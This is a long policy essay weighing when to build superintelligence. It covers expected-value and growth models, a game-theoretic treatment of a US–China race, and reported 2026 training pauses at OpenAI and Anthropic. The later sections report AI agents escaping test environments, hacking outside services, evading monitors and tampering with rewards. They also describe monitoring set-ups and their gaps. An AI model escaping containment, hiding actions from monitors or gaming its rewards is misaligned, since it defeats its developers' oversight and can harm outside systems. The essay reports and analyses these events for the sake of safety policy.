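About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive is an expected loss of 830 million lives, about as many as die in 13 years at the current rate. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths from its first day, delaying it by more than 13 years to remove the risk would lose more lives than it saved. No machine could work that fast, so the break-even delay is longer, even without counting people not yet born.

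Counting them makes an enormous difference. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies, and how many of those lives each year of delay would lose. The numbers are vast, but he concluded that anyone trying to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

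The result depends on giving people who might never exist the same weight as people who already do. It supports a long delay but not a permanent ban. If reaching that future requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would also lose most of it.

This view still gives a reason to launch eventually, because other disasters can happen during the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares the one-off risk of launching with the ongoing risk from everything else. People should launch when another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by only as much as a year of waiting would expose them to other catastrophes. Suppose that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. People should then launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 22 years if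 it starts at 10%.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that much larger risks would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival. Bostrom's 2026 model comes close to calculating how large those risks could be.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now would kill everyone with probability *x*, it increases average life expectancy whenever

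(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes mainly from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety improves. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

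(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. If it removes half each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3%. When the risk starts at 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes at least a fifth of the remaining risk each year. A 10% risk with 10% yearly progress therefore justifies no wait here, although it justified a wait of 22 years in the example based on Binder's model.

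Slow progress on safety can also make waiting pointless in this model. When superintelligence has a 50% risk of killing everyone, the best delay is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, but zero if it removes only 1%. At the slower rate, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

This advice depends heavily on its assumptions. Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades, which Bostrom represents with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. With the same risk and no progress, people should never launch. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, launching immediately is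 again best in both cases.

Bostrom's more detailed models have two stages. Before a capable system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study the system itself and use it to help with safety research, so he expects safety to improve quickly at first and then slowly. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best pause in these models tends to come after the system is built and before its full release, and to last months or a few years.

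In one version, the decision-makers initially assign equal probability to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they improve the average result, because the decision-makers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

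The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65, although, if Bostrom is right, people his age should benefit more than the young from an early launch. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, a commenter complained that the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply was that the paper's view of ethics might be one part of a more plausible whole, and that the writer would not endorse it all things considered.

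There is another reason not to read 97% as an acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that the probability can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 56 years, so it would pass the test. Hardly anyone would agree to it. The 97% figure is based on average life expectancy, but whether a gamble is acceptable also depends on who decides and who bears the loss.

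### Growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from wealth instead of lifespan. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should stop at once.

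How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop using the same technology after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

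This is because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's figures, an average American now has a wellbeing of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level, a person should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of losing the 6 to gain the extra 1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of this gain anyway, so in Jones's second model the acceptable risk halves to about 7%.

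That second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and allows AI to reduce deaths. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halved the death rate. The rise is large because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the risk of dying. Caring more about the future can also raise the acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate almost as far as the model allows, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and halved mortality rises above 90%, because many future generations would also live longer.

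Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would justify more caution. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI until it is less dangerous. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile. Jones mentions a related result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harm is partly irreversible.

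Both authors' limits can be converted into the terms of the worked example. If building breaks even at a given risk and the benefit is 100, the loss must be 100 × (1 − risk) ÷ risk.

| Model | What success brings | Highest acceptable risk | Loss, if the benefit is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 3 |
| Bostrom | The same, with a 3% discount rate | 44% | 130 |
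| Jones, γ close to 1 | 10% growth | 35% | 190 |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | 200 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 240 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 1,300 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth | 4.9% | 1,900 |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 10% growth | 1.9% | 5,200 |

The loss varies more than a thousandfold across these rows, even though none of them weights the very distant future as heavily as *Astronomical Waste* does. Much of the disagreement about building superintelligence may therefore be about what people stand to gain and lose, and better estimates of the danger would not resolve it.

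Suppose again that the risk is 10%, that waiting reduces later value by 10% (about four years of ordinary deaths, in Bostrom's terms) and that research catches 80% of the dangers. Building now is then best only in the first row of the table, and a permanent ban is best only in the last. Waiting is best in the six rows between, though it is only just better than building now when the loss is 130. If research caught only half the dangers, a ban would also be better than waiting in the row with a loss of 1,900.

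## Would rival states keep to a ban?

Even if the world would do better to wait, an individual government might not. Many opponents of a ban argue that each great power gains by building superintelligence whatever the others do, so any ban would collapse. People who make this race argument can accept that a race might end in catastrophe and still believe that either side would be worse off if it stopped.

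Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in 2024. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, later used it against the Statement on Superintelligence. He argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

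The race argument is an objection to one country stopping alone, which the Statement did not ask for. It applies more to the bill from Sanders and Casar, which could bind American companies while Chinese ones carried on. A treaty would bind both the United States and China, so the race argument defeats the case for a treaty only if at least one of them would cheat.

### Two states and one prize

Suppose that two equally capable states can each build superintelligence or hold back. A state that builds alone gains 100, and its rival loses 100. If anybody builds, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each state an amount *D* and leaves no prize to enjoy. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the prize and the loss cancel out on average. A state can then expect the following:

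| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −90 − 0.1 × *D* |
| Build | 90 − 0.1 × *D* | −0.1 × *D* |

If *D* is below 900, building is better in both columns. With *D* at 500, building gets a state 40 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −50 instead of −140 if its rival builds. Both states therefore build and get −50 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation the race argument describes.

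When *D* is above 900, a state no longer wants to build alone. With *D* at 2,000, building alone is worth −110, so two states that expect restraint from each other will both hold back. But a state that expects its rival to build still does better by building too, which is worth −200, than by holding back, which is worth −290. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects the other to do.

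The example also shows how much trust restraint requires. If a state thinks that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > 900 ÷ *D*

At a *D* of 1,000, a government must be 90% sure that its rival will keep to the ban. At 2,000 it needs to be 45% sure, and at 10,000 only 9%. Governments that fear the disaster more need less trust in their rivals.

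Inspections make trust easier and reduce the reward for cheating. If a rival has a probability *d* of discovering a secret project early enough to catch up, cheating is worth 90 × (1 − *d*) − 0.1 × *D*, so a state gains from it only if *D* is below 900 × (1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.9, the limit falls from 900 to 90. Even the two states in the prisoner's dilemma, with *D* at 500, could keep to a ban if the chance of timely discovery was above about 44%, which is a much weaker requirement than von Neumann's world authority.

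Detection is timely only if it leaves other states enough time to respond. A state that is far behind cannot catch up however early it finds a rival's project, and an intelligence explosion might leave too little time for anyone to respond.

The example assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder carried an independent 10% risk of disaster, a race between two would carry a 19% risk. A state would then hold back even if its rival was building, provided *D* was above 1,000.

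### When does a pause serve a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a more detailed model. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement. Those two have an obvious interest in showing that a moratorium could work, but readers can check the algebra.

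In the game, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

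1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is a state's lead and σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, this raises a 50% chance of winning to about 82%.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state will pause too when *C* is at least

(*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1

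If its rival races, the state will still pause when *C* is at least

(0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds for *C*:

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
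| Frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | Always | 1.0 |
| Its laggard | 3.7 | 16.8 |

In the first case, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, a joint pause and a race are both stable, as in the simpler example when *D* is above 900. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When the lead is large and *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. The paper calls this Subversion. Above 3.7, the laggard also prefers to pause.

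These thresholds are low. A *C* of 1.6 means a catastrophe is only 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and most people would presumably rate extinction as far worse than that. On these assumptions, a rational government would at least want a joint pause, and racing is not the best reply to every choice a rival makes, contrary to the race argument.

But a pause in this model differs from a ban, because two paused states still finish the race and one of them wins without risk. Pausing therefore means building more slowly and with perfect safety, the best that supporters of a conditional prohibition could hope for. The model cannot show that states would accept a permanent ban, or a conditional one whose conditions scientists might never meet.

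The same assumption explains why a state would pause while its rival raced. If the two states are equal, the one that pauses still wins 18% of the time, and always safely, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A state that actually stopped building could not win, so it would not have this reason to stop.

The paper also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed that racing brings. If that number is 10% instead of 15%, the threshold for a joint pause between equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.2, while the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 6.7. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who were not asked about this model.

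Policy depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more afraid. They cite the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence that it would drop out of a race.

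In an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors who know more about one another's progress may take greater risks. Roussel and colleagues likewise suspect that a moratorium is more stable when neither side knows exactly who is ahead. Inspectors would therefore do better to reveal whether a state is training a forbidden model than how good its researchers are.

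### Different fears and unruly companies

In both models, the two states agree about the danger. Suppose that, with *D* at 2,000, one government puts the risk of disaster at 10% and the other at 2%. The confident government values building alone at 98 − 40 = 58, so it builds. The cautious one would have preferred mutual restraint, but it now builds too, because it values building at −200 and holding back at −290. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race. A research finding that persuaded only the cautious government would change nothing, since that government already wanted to stop.

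Governments may also trust their own scientists more than their rival's. Suppose that each state puts the risk at 2% if it wins and 20% if the other side does. With *D* at 2,000, holding back while the rival builds is worth −480, and joining the race is worth −211. The advantage of joining grows from 90 to 269, and each government can honestly describe racing as a safety measure. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, made a similar argument in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

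A government can also sincerely promise to keep a ban but be unable to enforce it, because private companies do most of the building. Suppose that a state is 95% sure of the rival government's good faith but thinks that each of that country's five leading companies has an independent 10% chance of continuing in secret. Its confidence that the country will keep the ban is then 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or 56%. That is enough when *D* is 2,000, but when *D* is 1,500 the state would need 60%.

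Companies can also put pressure on governments openly. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians pursue their own interests at home, where the next election may matter more to them than the national interest over decades. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A treaty on superintelligence would threaten at least some of that value.

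Some company leaders might welcome a rule that also bound their competitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A player in the world of Trust would say something similar. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, mentions the remark in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that a moratorium is in the great powers' own interest because they could lose control of military systems that depend on AI, which he thinks no nation wants. He is probably right, but states in a prisoner's dilemma race even though they don't want the result. His argument also needs to assume that each state would stop if the other did.

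### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The United States and China have taken first steps towards discussing the danger. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led an initial round of talks in the United States in September 2026, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

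*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement gave no date for opening the incident channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build.

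The channel might still be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Such rules would also partly solve the problem of governments not knowing what their companies are doing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was less hopeful. He thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, partly because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

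Bessent set out slightly larger ambitions on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer, which would matter more for a future ban than the hotline does. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

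Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The next day, in Washington, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that he gave no details.

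Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement also requires little of either side, because few leaders want a machine to start a war without them. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, so it is weak evidence that the two countries would accept limits on that competition.

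The outcome of the promised November exchange is unclear. udn reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as uncertain. Bessent and He also did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The teams may have met quietly on the 27th, but if so, they had produced no public result.

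### Does either government want to slow down?

Trump's public position is that the United States must win. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said after the Shenzhen meeting. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this means a *W* close to 1, the value least favourable to a pause. In the same week he said that both he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulations, so he does not seem to reject every joint rule. But he has shown no interest in a ban, which would go much further than moderate regulation.

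China's government has used more cooperative language without offering to stop. On 28 September its foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Prominent Chinese advisers have been blunter. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, responded to American executives' calls for a slower pace by telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

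These men do not speak for the state, although the Free Press Journal calls them leaders. Gao also made an exception, saying he thought regulators might restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Supporters of a ban fear much the same systems. China could therefore reject a general slowdown and still consider a narrower limit, although Gao did not propose a treaty.

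Britain, which has less to lose from a halt than either of the two larger powers, has also declined to support a ban. Hunt wants Britain to lead the effort because it helped to negotiate earlier arms treaties and started the series of AI safety summits. It could perhaps bring the two powers together, but it cannot assure either that the other would keep to a ban.

American chip controls may make that assurance harder to give. In the model, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises from 1.6 when the states are equal to 3.7 when the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, because a country that expects to lose has more reason to gamble. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump has acknowledged, and a larger Chinese chip industry would make it harder for inspectors to account for every chip. But a bigger American lead would make it safer for the United States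 to stop first.

None of these statements shows whether the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or merely distrust each other. Both a state that would race regardless and one that would gladly stop if it could trust its rival have good reason to say they must stay ahead. An offer to stop if the other side did the same and let inspectors in would be better evidence. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have made such an offer in public.

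## Have pauses bought useful time for research?

A pause is supposed to give research on the danger time to catch up. Until 2026, no leading company had publicly stopped training a model on safety grounds, so people could only argue about pauses in the abstract. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so that year, which provides some evidence about what companies do with the time.

### A letter asking for six months

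On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Bengio. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

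No leading company paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a six-month pause might have delayed OpenAI very little. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks pausing made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says the question was always what people would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

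This is a fair criticism of a pause for alignment research, but the signatories asked mainly for safety rules and audits. Several failures in 2026 happened because somebody had set up a test environment badly, and companies could have agreed in 2023 on how to seal one off. But they would have been harder to interest in the problem before anything had escaped.

### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a different unreleased model, might be able to attack well-protected systems without much human help, an ability that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, classes as critical. OpenAI committed to slowing Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*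 (2026), this may have been the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems without permission. The British AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident. When Anthropic described its response, Nolan (2026) called the company the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause. In late September Reuters reported, following the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

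| What stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for restarting | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring | Stricter isolation; monitoring of all such training that uses tools |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Smaller runs came first, to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour |
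| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to flaws that AI agents found when told to break out | No internet access during frontier training |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still shelved at the end of September | Unclear | Unclear |
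| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Four incidents of unauthorised action | Over by 31 August | Testers commit to common safety practices | Sealed environments, explicit limits in the instructions, live monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks; some still closed on 31 August | Automatic monitoring, or a manual review | A classifier that detects attempts to escape |

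Most of these halts involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI ended the September pause by resuming training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These halts were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations throughout August. The company released Astra on 3 September, when its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The large run had restarted six days earlier, but it was for later versions of the model.

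They were also short compared with the pace of AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumes, stopping all progress for two weeks would make those tasks about 8% shorter than they would otherwise be, and stopping for a year would make them 88% shorter. The biologists' 1974 pause lasted seven months, and their whole field took part.

Anthropic announced a longer delay in November. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) covers both the delay and Amodei's second essay on the subject. The company has postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic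 will extend it if the security work is not good enough by January. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has so far found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

### What the companies did with the time

Most of the work was security engineering. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger barriers between its agents and the internet, so that a single breach should not let an agent out. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing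 power as the activity it monitors, and says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

It probably made sense to stop the agents before rebuilding the environments that had failed to contain them. A pause can also free people for safety work, which is short of staff. In the spring, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and shelved most new product features. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August.

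It is harder to say whether the models became better behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model very difficult tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But the test compares two different models, and OpenAI credits the improvement to long-running work that began in Astra's pretraining. The test does not show how much two weeks of pausing contributed.

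Three weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI had to stop again because another model had reached the internet. It used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, so the August repairs had left some serious flaws in place. OpenAI fixed these and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents may still be able to do so with some effort.

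OpenAI also stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, and they now train with stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards justify it, but that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

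The clearest case of a pause improving training is one Anthropic made before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by the spring its staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating, and others set tasks that were impossible without cheating. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

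Anthropic later tested how much this kind of fault matters by training a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and interfered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better. The result is useful evidence about one cause of misalignment and suggests that cleaning up training environments is worth some delay. The experiment did not need a pause, since researchers could have run it while other training continued.

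The April freeze also shows that a developer can miss a problem during a pause if nobody is looking for it. Anthropic was checking its training environments, but the incidents it disclosed in July happened in tests run by outside organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar points out that the earliest incident also took place in April and went undetected for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look. Anthropic has admitted that its checks before release gave no warning of such severe misalignment.

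### Making pauses regular

All these halts followed an alarm or a company's private judgement. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a more systematic scheme in which developers regularly test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or required by law. However, competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel.

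In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The sentence that Reece (2026) quotes says only that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, not that anyone should use that option yet. But preparation has to start before a pause is needed, because inspectors and legal powers take time to set up. In August Anthropic said that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

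Amodei went further in September. In an earlier essay he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he thought that a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
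2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Under this plan, companies would train models more slowly but would not pause. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the summer's worst incident, which involved agents the public had no access to. It also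 would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a better one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turns the plan into five principles for legislation. The most novel is a speed limit on using AI to build AI. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic already waits 14 days before using it for research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

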